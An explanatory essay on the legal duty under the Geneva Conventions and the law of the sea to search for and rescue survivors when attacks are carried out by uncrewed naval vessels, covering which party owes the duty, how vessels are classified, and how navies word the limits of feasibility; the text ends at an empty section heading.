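# Uncrewed naval vessels and the duty to rescue survivors at sea

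## The vessels, the survivors and the rules

An uncrewed naval vessel is a powered craft that an armed force sends onto or under the water with nobody aboard. Surface craft are called uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), and underwater craft are called uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs). A person may steer the craft by radio, its own software may steer it, or they may share control. Navies first used these craft mainly to hunt mines and gather intelligence. In October 2022 Ukraine sent several armed USVs and aerial drones against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, and attacks by uncrewed boats have since become a regular part of war at sea.

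After a sinking, Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the warring sides to search for the people left in the water, friend and enemy alike, and pick them up. The states that agreed to this fought at sea with crewed ships and aircraft, and a crewed ship usually has boats, blankets and somewhere to put a survivor. *Uncrewed Boats Are Changing the Way Wars Are Fought at Sea* (Marine Technology News, 2023) explains that designers of uncrewed craft save weight and money by leaving out such things, including life-rafts and life-jackets.

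Suppose an uncrewed boat hits a corvette, a small warship, at night, sixty miles from land. The boat is destroyed and the corvette sinks within minutes. About seventy sailors survive, some of them burned. A few are in rafts and the rest are in the water. A second boat of the same type is still circling, and its operator, in a room several hundred kilometres away, can see the survivors on a screen. That boat has no ladder, no raft and no deck where survivors could lie. The attacking navy's nearest crewed ship is a day's sailing away.

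Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) argue in *Naval robots and rescue* that Article 18 requires "all possible measures", which may amount to none if the only craft within reach cannot help. Sailors could then drown without anyone having broken the rule.

### What a vessel can do for people in the water

*Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a study by García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 60 military programmes for uncrewed vessels in 17 countries between 2019 and 2024. Almost half of the craft can carry weapons, from machine guns to mines, torpedoes and missiles. The researchers verified 43 attacks, nearly all in the Black Sea and the Red Sea, with one in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024. They excluded incidents they could not confirm, so the true total is probably higher.

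Most of these craft displace ten tonnes or less (displacement is roughly the weight of the loaded vessel), and none with a published weight exceeds 500 tonnes. The Magura, the Corsair, the Orca and Sea Hunter give an idea of the range. The figures for the first three come from their makers or operators, and those for Sea Hunter from Sparrow and colleagues.

| Vessel | Kind | Length | Range | Payload |
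|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magura V5 (Ukraine) | one-way USV | 5.5 m | about 830 km | 320 kg, normally explosive |
| Corsair (United States) | returning USV | 7.3 m | about 1,850 km | about 450 kg |
| Sea Hunter (United States) | large returning USV | 40 m | thousands of km | surveillance sensors |
| Orca (United States) | UUV | 26 m with its payload section | about 12,000 km | about 8 tons |

A one-way vessel like the Magura destroys itself in its attack, so any help for survivors has to come from another boat in the group, an aircraft or a ship, or through a radio message. A returning vessel is still there after the ship has sunk, which makes it the harder case for its owner. By weight alone, a Corsair could carry about five adults in wet clothes, and fewer if it is already loaded with sensors or weapons. Small rescues are still possible. Novelly (2026) reported in *In apparent first, Navy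 drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* that an American boat of this type picked up a helicopter crew from the sea in June 2026. Rescuing seventy sailors would take a vessel nearer to Sea Hunter's size, with space and equipment that Sea Hunter's designers had no reason to include.

Returning vessels also fight in more ways than they did a few years ago. In September 2026 a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 sank a Russian USV with a machine gun (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026, *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat*). Sutton (2026), in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, called it the first combat between two naval drones. Nobody was aboard either craft, so there was nobody to rescue, and the problem would largely go away if all naval battles were like that one. Other Ukrainian boats now launch flying strike drones (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine is launching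 strike-drones from everything*). A boat that attacks this way can survive the attack and still be some distance from the people it has put in the water.

Range matters because a long-range uncrewed craft can operate beyond the reach of its own side's crewed ships. Sparrow and colleagues see less need for rescue equipment on a boat whose operators sit in a manned ship nearby, since that ship can carry out the rescue. A boat that has crossed several hundred kilometres on its own may be the only vessel near the survivors. Distance to shore also matters. Höller (2026), in *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port*, reported that the Russian corvette *Merkury* was in the port of Benghazi when Ukraine sank it in November 2026. Other boats and people ashore are close by in a harbour, but there may be no one nearby sixty miles out.

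How survivors are noticed depends on how the vessel is controlled. A remote operator sees the camera picture and can report survivors within seconds of noticing them, but only while the radio link works, and the link is an obvious target for an enemy with jamming equipment. A vessel running on its own software has to detect survivors itself. Sparrow and colleagues thought detecting single swimmers was a formidable problem, and considered detecting life rafts or lit life-jackets more realistic.

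Remote control mostly fails under water. Within a short distance, seawater absorbs the radio frequencies that could carry video, so a submerged craft must communicate by sound, which travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second and carries little data. At a range of 30 kilometres, a message and its reply take forty seconds, and the reply can't include live video. Any signal also helps the enemy find the craft, so a vehicle that survives by hiding has good reason to stay silent. A cable between the vehicle and its controller allows remote control at short range, and a submarine can leave behind a device that transmits a short burst once the submarine has gone. Neither allows continuous steering in combat, so designers give uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) more autonomy than surface craft. If a UUV torpedoes a ship, its owners may not learn for hours that there were people in the water.

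### Who counts as shipwrecked

Under Article 12 of *Geneva Convention II* (1949), the term "shipwrecked" applies whatever the cause and includes people who come down in the sea in an aircraft or out of one. A pilot in a dinghy is therefore shipwrecked in the same sense as a sailor whose corvette has sunk, whether a missile, an uncrewed boat or an engine fire put them there.

Article 13 lists the people the Convention protects. They include members of the armed forces, and of militias and resistance movements that meet certain conditions, such as carrying their arms openly. The article also covers civilians who travel with the forces, including supply contractors, war correspondents and civilian members of military aircrews. It covers the crews of the warring parties' merchant ships and civil aircraft as well, unless another rule of international law treats them better.

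That leaves out many people who might be in the water, such as ferry passengers, fishermen, refugees and the crew of a neutral tanker. Article 16 of the Fourth Geneva Convention provides for some help to shipwrecked civilians, but only as far as military considerations allow. Additional Protocol I closed most of this gap in 1977. Its Article 8 extends the term "shipwrecked" to military and civilian persons who are in peril "at sea or in other waters" because of a misfortune to themselves or to the ship or aircraft carrying them.

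About two million people crew the world's merchant fleet, according to Zeith's *Waging warfare at sea*, and fishing adds several million more. In October 2026, a drone attack sank a cargo vessel in the Black Sea near Romania, killing one crew member and leaving three missing, according to ABC News' *A drone hit and sank a cargo vessel* (2026). The three missing were shipwrecked people regardless of the ship's flag or the type of drone that hit it.

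Under Protocol I, shipwrecked people must refrain from hostile acts, so a survivor who opens fire from a raft loses the protection. They must also be in danger through misfortune, so a combat diver who enters the water on purpose, as part of a mission, is not shipwrecked. According to the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross, which looks after the Geneva Conventions), shipwrecked status lasts through the rescue until the person acquires another status. A sailor whom the enemy picks up usually becomes a prisoner of war.

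### Which rules bind

The first paragraph of Article 18 applies "after each engagement" and binds the "Parties to the conflict", meaning the states or armed groups doing the fighting. They must "search for and collect" anyone who is shipwrecked, wounded or sick, and must do so "without delay" and by "all possible measures". They must also protect these people from pillage and ill-treatment, ensure "their adequate care" and search for the dead. Most of the argument about uncrewed vessels is over what "possible" means.

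The Second Geneva Convention binds every state. Zeith, a legal adviser at the ICRC, describes it as the only universally ratified treaty written specifically for naval conflict. Most of it applies only to wars between states. In a civil war, an article common to all four Geneva Conventions applies instead, and it requires that the wounded, sick and shipwrecked "shall be collected and cared for". That article binds an armed group using explosive boats as much as the government it is fighting.

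Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it. The United States, which has one of the largest uncrewed naval programmes, signed it but never ratified it. Customary law, which consists of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, imposes many of the same duties on states outside the treaty. These include the duty to search for, collect and evacuate the shipwrecked, which applies in both wars between states and civil wars. Lawyers often cite this duty as Rule 109, its number in the ICRC's study of customary law and in the guide entry *Wounded and sick persons*.

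The law of the sea adds a separate duty that does not depend on war. Under Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state must require the masters of its ships to help people in danger of being lost at sea, where they can do so without serious danger to the ship or those aboard. Papanicolopulu (2022), in *The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea*, counts 168 parties to the treaty and notes that states and leading scholars regard the duty as customary law. Demeyere, Henckaerts and colleagues (2016), in *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention*, explain that most of the Law of the Sea Convention continues to apply in wartime alongside the Geneva rules. They are less sure about the safety and search-and-rescue treaties of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Some of these do not exempt warships, and the lawyers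 found "no clear answer" on how far they apply during a war. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) treats the question as still open.

The San Remo Manual is a restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of legal and naval experts completed in 1994. By their own account, they also developed the law a little. Its numbered rules resemble those of a treaty, but the manual itself does not bind any state. Navies still rely on it heavily because no other document covers the subject in one place, and Demeyere and colleagues judged that it was still mostly accurate. It is dated, however, on uncrewed vessels. A small group of experts began a revision in 2019, but the pandemic delayed the work, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law hosted the new expert group's first meeting in September 2025. IMRF, the international federation of sea-rescue organisations, has joined as an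 observer and wants the new text to address search and rescue in wartime.

Discipline may require officers to follow their navy's manual, but the manual cannot release their state from a treaty. Manuals can, however, change how a rule is interpreted. The Second Convention, for instance, prohibits hospital ships from using secret codes in their communications. Satellite links now encrypt almost everything, several states challenged the rule in their military manuals, and the ICRC's updated Commentary concluded that state practice was moving towards allowing encrypted satellite traffic. The interpretation of "possible" could similarly become stricter if enough navies wrote down what their uncrewed vessels must do for survivors, or looser if enough wrote that such vessels need do nothing.

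The ICRC's 2017 Commentary is the fullest interpretation of Article 18, and more than forty outside reviewers read its drafts. Lawyers give it a lot of weight, but like the San Remo Manual, it is not binding.

### Why navies rescue their enemies

For most of history, ships seldom had any duty to rescue people from other ships. Papanicolopulu traces the early rules to the shore, where survivors often risked being robbed or enslaved by locals. A French ordinance of 1681 ordered the king's subjects to do everything they could for the shipwrecked and made harming them punishable by death. Ships rarely helped each other, because a master seldom knew that another vessel was in trouble and could not safely bring his own alongside. Treaties first imposed a general duty on masters in 1910, by which time steam and radio had made it practical.

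The wartime duty to rescue developed separately. After many sailors died for lack of help at the battle of Lissa in the Adriatic in 1866, a conference drafted rules for war at sea, but the major naval powers held back and the rules never entered into force. States adopted the first binding rules at The Hague in 1899. In both cases, the duty arose after the means of rescue existed. With uncrewed vessels, the duty already exists, but the vessels taking over the fighting lack the means of rescue.

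Sparrow and colleagues give four reasons for keeping the duty. One is that everyone at sea gains from a general expectation of rescue, since anyone there may end up in the water, where even a healthy person will soon drown or die of exposure. The burden is usually small. Few ships ever have to act on the duty, and once an enemy ship has sunk, letting its crew die does almost nothing to win the war. But a ship that stops to rescue people is an easy target, so the duty starts only after the engagement and does not require taking unreasonable risks.

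This is also the reason that uncrewed vessels weaken most. Sparrow and colleagues observe that an engineer who designs a drone boat has little cause to fear floating in the sea and hoping for rescue. The same goes for an operator ashore, and perhaps for a government that has replaced most of its sailors with machines. They reply that wars will involve both crewed and uncrewed vessels for a long time, and that troop transports and merchant ships will go on carrying people. This is a fair reply for any state that still has sailors or seafarers to lose, but it has less force for an armed group that fights at sea only with explosive boats.

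The other reasons do not depend on expecting anything in return. Families suffer badly when they cannot find out whether a son or a wife is dead, or have no body to bury, and this is the best argument for the part of Article 18 on searching for the dead. Hope also matters, whatever the result. Sparrow and colleagues hold that abandoning people is an evil in addition to their deaths, so a sailor who dies while others are searching has not suffered the same wrong as one for whom nobody looked. A search can therefore be worth making even when it will probably fail.

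The last reason, which Sparrow and colleagues borrow from Rousseau, is that states make war on one another and individuals are enemies only because they fight. A sailor in the water has stopped fighting and is, morally, "just another human being in need". Legally, the change is less complete, since rescuers may not harm him but may still take him prisoner.

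## Deciding who owes the duty when nobody is aboard

Article 18 binds the "Parties to the conflict" and does not mention a captain, a crew or a ship. Its wording therefore counts against any argument by an uncrewed boat's owners that the duty lapses because nobody is aboard to carry it out. On a crewed warship, the captain decides whether to turn back for the people in the water. An uncrewed boat has no captain on the scene, so the practical question is which people on each side must act, and when.

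### After each engagement

The ICRC notes in its casebook that armies must look for the wounded at all times, but navies only after each engagement. Biller (2017), in *Cyber Operations and GCII Article 18's "End of Engagements" Clause*, illustrates the danger to rescuers with the German battleship *Bismarck*, which sank in May 1941 with a crew of 2,200. Two British ships rescued 110 men but left after a submarine alarm, and all but five of the others died.

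The ICRC's 2017 Commentary, which Biller quotes, describes an engagement as "a battle between armed forces" and includes attacks from the air or from land that cause casualties at sea. An operator who steers a boat from a room ashore is therefore taking part in an engagement, whatever the law calls the boat. Article 4 of the Second Geneva Convention does not release an attacker on shore from the duty, because it settles which treaty protects a wounded person. When land and naval forces fight each other, the article applies the Convention "only to forces on board ship", and a drone operator ashore is not on board. But its next sentence places forces who go ashore under the First Convention, which covers war on land.

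It is harder to say when an engagement has ended. Barker (2017) points out in *The Sea is Still Cruel* that fleets no longer meet and fight until one side wins, and that a ship can be under attack without its crew knowing. The Commentary offers no fixed test. Each person acting for a party must judge in good faith, at their own level, when it becomes possible to help.

When a single one-way boat attacks, it is easy to tell when the engagement ends, because nothing is left to fight with once the boat has exploded. When boats attack in a group, the engagement continues while others are still running in. The corvette example from the previous section is harder, because the ship has sunk and a second boat is circling with no target left. Its commander could call the engagement unfinished for as long as the boat has fuel, but that would be hard to defend as a good-faith judgement. Rescue can wait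 until an engagement ends in order to spare rescuers from enemy fire, and the boat carries nobody. A crewed ship on its way to the scene still faces that danger, so its captain may still have to wait.

The duty becomes stricter once the engagement is over because, according to Biller's account of the Commentary, a party then has fewer security grounds for refusing to help.

If an engagement is a battle between military units, a drone attack on an unarmed merchant ship is not one, even though Article 13 protects the merchant crews of the warring parties. Customary Rule 109 closes this gap because it applies whenever circumstances permit, and an engagement is only the main example.

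Opposing commanders can also agree to let rescuers work undisturbed, and according to the Commentary they can do so orally and on the spot. Biller advises them to include a ban on cyber-attacks. If uncrewed boats are nearby, the agreement ought to cover them and jamming as well. But an officer on an enemy ship cannot hail a boat with nobody aboard, so the two sides need a channel that reaches whoever controls it.

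### Parties to the conflict

The party to the conflict owes the duty, and its officers perform it. Barker describes a ship's captain as an agent of the party, so the party remains bound when there is no captain. Longworth and Dalman, in *Rescue at Sea in Armed Conflict*, reach the same conclusion for armed USVs. In their reading, Article 18 applies first to commanders on the spot or nearby, and if there are none, the party must take other measures. Demeyere and colleagues write that every organ of the party must assess in good faith, at its own level, what is possible.

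In the corvette example, the operator who sees seventy people in the water commands no ship and cannot send one, but can report their position and a rough count and keep the camera on them. The mission commander knows whether other boats are still attacking, and can order the second boat to stay. Fleet headquarters knows where its own ships and aircraft are, and can contact a rescue centre, a neutral ship or the enemy. The government can approach other states, and it decided long before the attack what resources the fleet would have.

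Each of these people could truthfully say that they could not have carried out a rescue alone. Because the duty binds the party to the conflict, the test has to be what they could have done together. If the operator reports the survivors and headquarters ignores the message, the party has failed in its duty even though the operator has not. If the operator never reports them, the party can't plead that headquarters was unaware, because the operator's knowledge counts as the party's.

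When a vessel runs on its own software, fewer people are involved and nobody watches events as they happen, so the judgement falls to whoever launched the vessel or first receives its report. Under the Commentary, people acting for the party are expected to make a good-faith assessment, so a computer program can't make it for them.

Submarines already raise a similar problem. On 4 March 2026 the American submarine USS *Charlotte* torpedoed the Iranian frigate *Dena* off Sri Lanka, and Sri Lankan and Indian rescuers saved about thirty people. Theatrum Belli's *L’obligation de secours aux naufragés à l’heure de la guerre contemporaine* accepts that nobody could reasonably expect the submarine to take the survivors aboard. The American duty remained, however, and the military operations centre was better placed than the submarine to carry it out. Similarly, under the US Navy's legal handbook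 for commanders, if a rescue would put a submarine in undue danger or stop its mission, its crew should pass the survivors' location to a ship, aircraft or shore facility that can help.

Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* finds no breach even if the *Charlotte* never called for help, because the frigate had sent a distress call, rescuers arrived within the hour, and American forces almost certainly knew that help was coming. Theatrum Belli applies the same division of labour between attacker and rescuers to drones. But this reasoning may not hold if a corvette sinks before its crew can send a distress call, since the attacker may be the only one who knows there are people in the water.

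The defending side owes the duty as well. Longworth and Dalman suggest it may need to set aside more of its own resources for rescue, since it knows that an attacker using uncrewed boats cannot collect survivors. Alba Grembi (*In Rescue of Rescuers Amidst Naval Warfare*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2022) takes Article 18 to cover all vessels at a warring party's disposal, including its merchant ships. Under Article 21, the parties may appeal to the charity of neutral merchant ships but cannot require them to help. The appeal is optional under the treaty, but Demeyere and colleagues think a party that cannot carry out a rescue may have to make it. A navy that attacks with uncrewed boats will often be in that position.

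Under Rule 1 of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), the law of armed conflict binds the parties from the moment armed force begins. A state that opens hostilities with an uncrewed boat must therefore search for the people that first attack puts in the water.

Individuals may also have to answer for failing to rescue survivors. Barker cites the Commentary for the view that wilfully leaving shipwrecked people without assistance may amount to wilful killing, one of the "grave breaches" that states must prosecute, though he finds it unclear exactly when it would. In a remote team, the person most at risk of prosecution would probably be someone who knew of the survivors, had some means of helping and chose not to. It would be hard to blame an operator who reported the survivors promptly and had no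 other means of helping.

### Without delay

Barker explains that rescue must be quick because the human body cools about 25 times faster in water than in air. People may survive for only 15 minutes in freezing water and for as little as one to six hours in milder seas.

When the attacker is a crewed ship close by, most of the delay is the time its crew takes to turn round and lower a boat. With an uncrewed craft, much of the delay may come from passing a message up the chain of command. The operator may know about the survivors within seconds but the duty officer at headquarters only an hour later, which is too late for some of the people in the water. A party would struggle to justify counting the time from when headquarters found out if its own operator had been watching the survivors all along.

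An attacker who fires from far away may be unable to collect survivors without delay. Demeyere and colleagues hold that such an attacker must still consider other measures, such as reporting the sunken ship's position as precisely as possible to its own authorities, enemy and neutral vessels, or humanitarian organisations. The Commentary, as quoted by Just Security's lawyers, accepts that a submarine may have to leave the area before sending an alert, because a transmission could reveal its position. The same would apply to a UUV that survives its attack. Once a one-way boat has exploded, an alert can no longer reveal its position, although its operators may still want to protect other boats or a later attack.

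### Search for and collect

An uncrewed boat with no room for survivors may still be able to search for them. With a working camera, it can find people, count them and follow them as they drift. Demeyere and colleagues note that satellites and uncrewed aircraft can already help a party establish the number and location of survivors from a distance. A navy that cannot pick people up must still look for them if it can, and its uncrewed craft may be the best equipped in the area to do so.

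The duty to collect also leads to a duty of care. Survivors need medical treatment, food, water, shelter and clothing, which in practice means getting them to a crewed ship or to land. Longworth and Dalman hold that the attacking side must at least not obstruct a rescue. An armed boat still in the area must therefore be able to tell hospital ships and other rescue vessels from targets and keep out of their way.

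Remotely operated underwater vehicles with cameras can now find bodies that nobody could have recovered in 1949, and Demeyere and colleagues think that a party's access to such equipment may affect what counts as possible in the search for the dead. They treat a warship that sank with its crew inside as a war grave, which the enemy must respect.

Article 18 covers friend and enemy alike. But a force that attacks only with uncrewed boats has no sailors of its own in the water, so apart from civilians and neutrals, it rescues only enemies.

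### The master whom Article 98 needs

Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each state to impose the duty to rescue on the master of any ship flying its flag. Longworth and Dalman report that Ukraine has not registered the Magura or the Sea Baby, another of its attack boats, as a ship or a warship, so Article 98 may not apply to them.

A master may be the easiest of the three to supply. Longworth and Dalman find general acceptance that a commander could serve as master remotely, and the International Maritime Organization's guidelines for trials of autonomous ships already allow for remote operators. A remote master could not take people aboard a boat with no room for them, but the article requires masters to "render assistance", which is broader than rescue. They might meet this duty by telling coastguards and nearby ships what the boat's sensors show.

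The exception for serious danger covers the ship and those aboard, so on an uncrewed craft only the danger to the ship remains. Longworth and Dalman think the exception would protect an uncrewed vessel just as it protects a crewed one. That seems right on the wording, but the result is uncomfortable because a remote master could weigh an empty boat against the lives of people in the water. The article also limits the duty to what one may reasonably expect of the master, and a court could find it reasonable to expect the master to sacrifice a cheap boat to save several people.

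There is also some doubt about whether Article 98 applies in wartime. Papanicolopulu's *The duty to rescue at sea, in peacetime and in war* (2017) concludes that the duty to rescue applies in both, with adjustments for war, but the drafting history is less clear. One of the 1910 treaties that created the masters' duty expressly covered enemies in danger at sea. When the UN's International Law Commission later drafted the forerunner of Article 98, its rapporteur explained in 1951 that the draft left out the words about enemies because the Commission's rules on the subject concerned only peacetime. But Grembi points out that Article 98 has no exception for warships, whereas the main treaty on safety at sea merely encourages them to help.

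The second paragraph of Article 98 requires coastal states to support search and rescue services, whether or not the attacker has a ship or a master. Sri Lanka's rescue centre in Colombo coordinated the search for the *Dena*'s crew, and a similar centre could do the same after an attack by an uncrewed boat.

### Ship, warship, equipment or weapon

Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, found no accepted definition of a ship in the law of the sea. The Law of the Sea Convention seems to be written for ships with people aboard, since it requires flag states to ensure that each has a qualified master, officers and crew. Other treaties define ships for their own purposes. The 1973 treaty on pollution covers vessels of any type, including submersibles, while the rules on preventing collisions cover craft that can serve as transport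 on water.

Schmitt and Goddard saw a case for counting uncrewed craft as ships, because the Law of the Sea Convention is meant to be a comprehensive set of rules for the sea. They also saw that some states might resist, because ships have a right of passage through other countries' coastal waters and not every government wants to give that right to foreign drones. They thought it was too early for a firm conclusion.

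The test for a warship is stricter. Under Article 29, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's external marks, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed craft can easily meet the conditions on ownership and marks. Schmitt and Goddard thought that treating remote control as command would stretch the text, and that on a plain reading a craft with nobody aboard fails the condition on crew. They concluded that uncrewed craft could not be warships at the time, but allowed that the criteria might soften. More recently, Longworth and Dalman describe a growing acceptance that a USV's crew and commanding officer could both be remote.

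The United States has also moved toward treating uncrewed craft as vessels. Its 2007 handbook for commanders called them "other naval craft". When Chinese forces seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines in December 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that other states may not seize or board it. China returned it five days later. Schmitt and Goddard expected the next edition of the handbook to adopt the word "vessel" and claim a ship's navigational rights for these craft. The German navy's manual is more cautious and gives uncrewed craft immunity if the ship controlling them has it. The Newport Manual, an American-led expert restatement of naval law, includes a rule on attacking enemy warships "whether manned or unmanned", which implies that a warship can be uncrewed.

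Longworth and Dalman regard armed USVs as means of warfare, the legal term for weapons and the things that launch or carry them, whatever other status they have. This also helps explain how a drone boat that isn't a warship could have a right to attack, even though only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, including the use of force. Coastal missile batteries also sink ships without needing to be warships.

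The table follows each label through to Article 98. Its entries for equipment and weapons are inferences from the article's wording.

| Legal label | Whom Article 98 reaches on the attacking side | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | The remote master, if the law accepts one | Rights of passage |
| Warship | The remote commander, acting as master | Rights of passage and the right to attack |
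| Equipment of a crewed ship | The master of that ship | Immunity through the ship, on the German view |
| Weapon launched from shore | Nobody, unless the attacker has other ships nearby | The rules on using weapons apply |

Article 18 binds the party in every row and does not use the word "warship". The duty applies even if the craft had no right to attack, because Article 12 covers shipwreck from any cause and so protects survivors of lawful and unlawful attacks equally.

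Calling an uncrewed boat a "weapon" doesn't change what a navy can do for survivors. The navy still has a craft beside them, a working radio link and an operator watching them through the boat's camera. It might still prefer the label, hoping that the boat would then be treated like a missile fired from hundreds of miles away.

The label matters elsewhere in the Second Convention. Article 14 allows warships to demand that hospital ships and merchant vessels hand over survivors, and Demeyere and colleagues interpret "warship" by the definition in Article 29. An uncrewed boat probably could not make that demand, and it would be ruled out anyway because it lacks the medical facilities the article requires. Longworth and Dalman add that a USV carrying survivors might count as a temporary medical transport.

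### When one side is an armed group

If an armed group sends the boats, most of this dispute does not arise. UNCLOS Article 29 covers only the armed forces of a state, so a group's boat cannot be a warship. Article 98 binds states, and a group has no flag under which to register a ship. The group's duty to rescue survivors comes from Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions and from customary law.

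Demeyere and colleagues explain that under common Article 3 a person is shipwrecked if hostilities or their direct effects have left them in peril in the water and in need of rescue. This can include people whose usual rescuers cannot reach them because of the fighting. So if the threat of explosive boats keeps a coastguard in harbour, the crew of a fishing boat that sinks in a storm may be shipwrecked under this rule, even though nobody attacked them.

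The duty in common Article 3 doesn't depend on the end of an engagement, and its text doesn't include the word "possible". *Article 8* (1977) of Additional Protocol II, a treaty on civil wars, requires all possible measures "whenever circumstances permit, and particularly after an engagement". The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it and covers only conflicts in which an armed group controls territory. Rule 109 has neither limit, so it is the safer rule for a planner to follow.

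A government that sinks an armed group's speedboat with a drone must search for the fighters in the water. A group with only explosive boats may be able to do little more than report the survivors' position, and it may have no official channel for doing so. It could report through the ICRC, which Common Article 3 allows to offer its services to both sides. If the group does pick people up, it will need somewhere ashore to hold them, because the Commentary concludes that detention in these conflicts should in principle take place on land.

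## Judging whether rescue was possible

Article 18 requires every possible measure and has no separate exception clause, so a navy that leaves people in the water has to argue that no further measure was possible. "Infeasibility exception" is shorthand for that argument.

Barker rejects a literal reading of "all possible measures" as anything a navy could physically do, because it would force ships and submarines into considerable danger, which no navy would accept. Governments and the ICRC agree that the duty has limits but word them differently, and the wording matters most when the craft at the scene is uncrewed.

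### Good faith on the facts at the time

Demeyere and colleagues describe the duty as one of conduct, also called an obligation of means, which a party must carry out with due diligence. A party has to do what it reasonably can, so deaths alone do not prove a breach. An attacker that ignores seventy survivors breaks the rule even if a passing trawler happens to save them.

Under the ICRC's 2017 Commentary, the test is a good-faith assessment of what was possible in the circumstances, so facts discovered later do not count against the person who made it. Suppose an operator searches the sea with a thermal camera for twenty minutes, finds two rafts and reports them. The next morning, a fishing boat finds six bodies in lifejackets three miles away. The operator should still be judged on whether twenty minutes was a proper search with that camera in those sea conditions.

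Due diligence also means trying to find out whether anyone needs rescue. *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (U.S. Navy, 2022) sets a similar standard for judging whether an attack would harm too many civilians. The commander must make "an honest and reasonable estimate" using the facts that are known or reasonably available. If the same standard applies to survivors, an operator who turns the camera away as soon as the target sinks cannot plead ignorance of the people in the water.

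How much a court should defer to the person who decided whether rescue was possible depends partly on that person's circumstances. Barker points out that naval commanders, especially in submarines, may have very little time and no lawyer to ask. That is a good reason to be lenient with a captain under fire, but a weaker reason to be lenient with an operator ashore, who is usually in less danger and can telephone a legal adviser. However, the operator sees only what the camera shows, and may mistake wreckage for people or people for wreckage. It seems fair to be lenient about what the operator noticed and stricter about what headquarters did with the operator's report.

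Whether rescue is possible can also change within hours. A rescue that is too dangerous at two in the morning may be safe at four, and a party that never reassessed its first decision would find it hard to show due diligence.

### How navies word the limit

The ICRC's *Article 18* (1949) requires "all possible measures" to search for and collect survivors. The looser phrase "whenever circumstances permit" appears only in its second paragraph, on local arrangements for evacuating the wounded and sick by sea from a besieged area. The Hague Convention of 1907, which governed the subject until 1949, told the warring sides to look for the shipwrecked "so far as military interests permit", and the Fourth Geneva Convention, also of 1949, has a similar limit for helping civilians. So the states had looser wording available and did not use it for search and collection. This counts against reading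 "possible" as "militarily convenient", though it does not prove what the states meant by the word.

National manuals give commanders more leeway. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 11-10B* (2022) lists the March 2022 edition of the American handbook as current, and that edition words the limit in several ways. The table gives the British manual and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* as Barker reports them. The last column is an inference from each wording.

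| Where the wording appears | Limit on the duty | Would danger to an empty boat count? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 18, first paragraph | "all possible measures" | The text leaves it open |
| ICRC Commentary of 2017 (Barker) | "major risk to its personnel" | No |
| British manual (Barker) | "consistent with their own security" | Perhaps, if the boat is part of the force |
| Pentagon manual (Barker) | No "undue risk" to lives, and no need to increase the risk to the commander's vessel | Perhaps, if the boat is a vessel |
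| American handbook, on people out of the fight (U.S. Navy) | "consistent with the security of their forces" | Perhaps, if the boat is part of the force |
| American handbook, on surface warfare (U.S. Navy) | "As far as military exigencies permit" | Yes, if the navy still needs the boat |
| American handbook, on reporting violations (U.S. Navy) | "When military interests permit" | Yes, on almost any ground |
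| US Navy Regulations, Article 0925 (U.S. Navy) | No "serious danger" to the officer or crew | No |

For a crewed ship, most of these wordings would lead to similar decisions, because a danger to the ship is a danger to the people in it. Under the ICRC's wording and the Navy Regulations, danger to an uncrewed boat is no excuse for failing to rescue, while "military interests" could excuse almost any failure. The handbook's chapter on protected people says the parties "are obligated" to take all possible measures, but its passage on surface warfare says only that navies "should" do so.

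The looser phrases can also affect whether anyone investigates. American commanders must report credible information that a violation of the law of war may have happened. The handbook's list of reportable incidents includes a failure to search for survivors, but only "when military interests permit" a search. An officer who believes the mission came first could decide there is nothing to report. Because a possible violation is enough to require a report, it would be safer to report the incident and let a superior judge whether the mission ruled out a search.

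The Newport Manual, the American-led restatement, reached its second edition in 2025. James Kraska, one of its authors, lists the changes in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). The editors added the ICRC's 2017 Commentary and French and Canadian military manuals to their sources. In the chapter on protected people, the only updates Kraska lists add the Red Crystal emblem, and none concerns rescue after an uncrewed attack.

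Two of the manual's changes bear indirectly on this question. It now classes the remotely controlled explosive boats used in the war in Ukraine as "weapons", not warships, and it accepts that an autonomous vessel can have its commander and crew ashore. If an explosive boat is a weapon, losing it is hard to describe as a threat to the force's security, just as losing a torpedo would be. A navy should not be able to call the boat a weapon to avoid a ship's duties and then call it part of its forces to keep it away from survivors.

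### Danger to the rescuers

Danger is the best-supported ground for not attempting a rescue. Every wording in the table allows for it in some form, and the dispute is over how much danger is enough. According to Barker, the Commentary accepts that almost anything a commander does under Article 18 involves some risk, and it lifts the requirement only when the risk to personnel is major. The Pentagon manual leaves more to the commander's judgement, as the ICRC's 1960 Commentary did.

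The two standards differ most when the danger is moderate. Suppose a frigate captain has an hours-old report of an enemy submarine in the area, but no contact. The ICRC's standard may still require the captain to stop and lower a boat, while the Pentagon's would allow the captain to leave because stopping would make the ship an easier target.

An uncrewed boat can stay among survivors without putting any of its owner's people at risk there, but people elsewhere may be in danger. A crewed ship or helicopter coming to collect the survivors may face enemy fire, and an enemy who traces the boat's control signals may be able to strike its operators. These dangers are proper grounds for judging that rescue was not possible if there is evidence of them in the particular case, such as a hostile aircraft on radar. A general fear that the enemy might be listening is not enough, because it would also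 have applied while the boat was attacking.

Even a major danger rules out only the rescue measures that would cause it. For example, a submarine captain who can't safely stop may still be able to send the survivors' position an hour later.

### Danger to the mission

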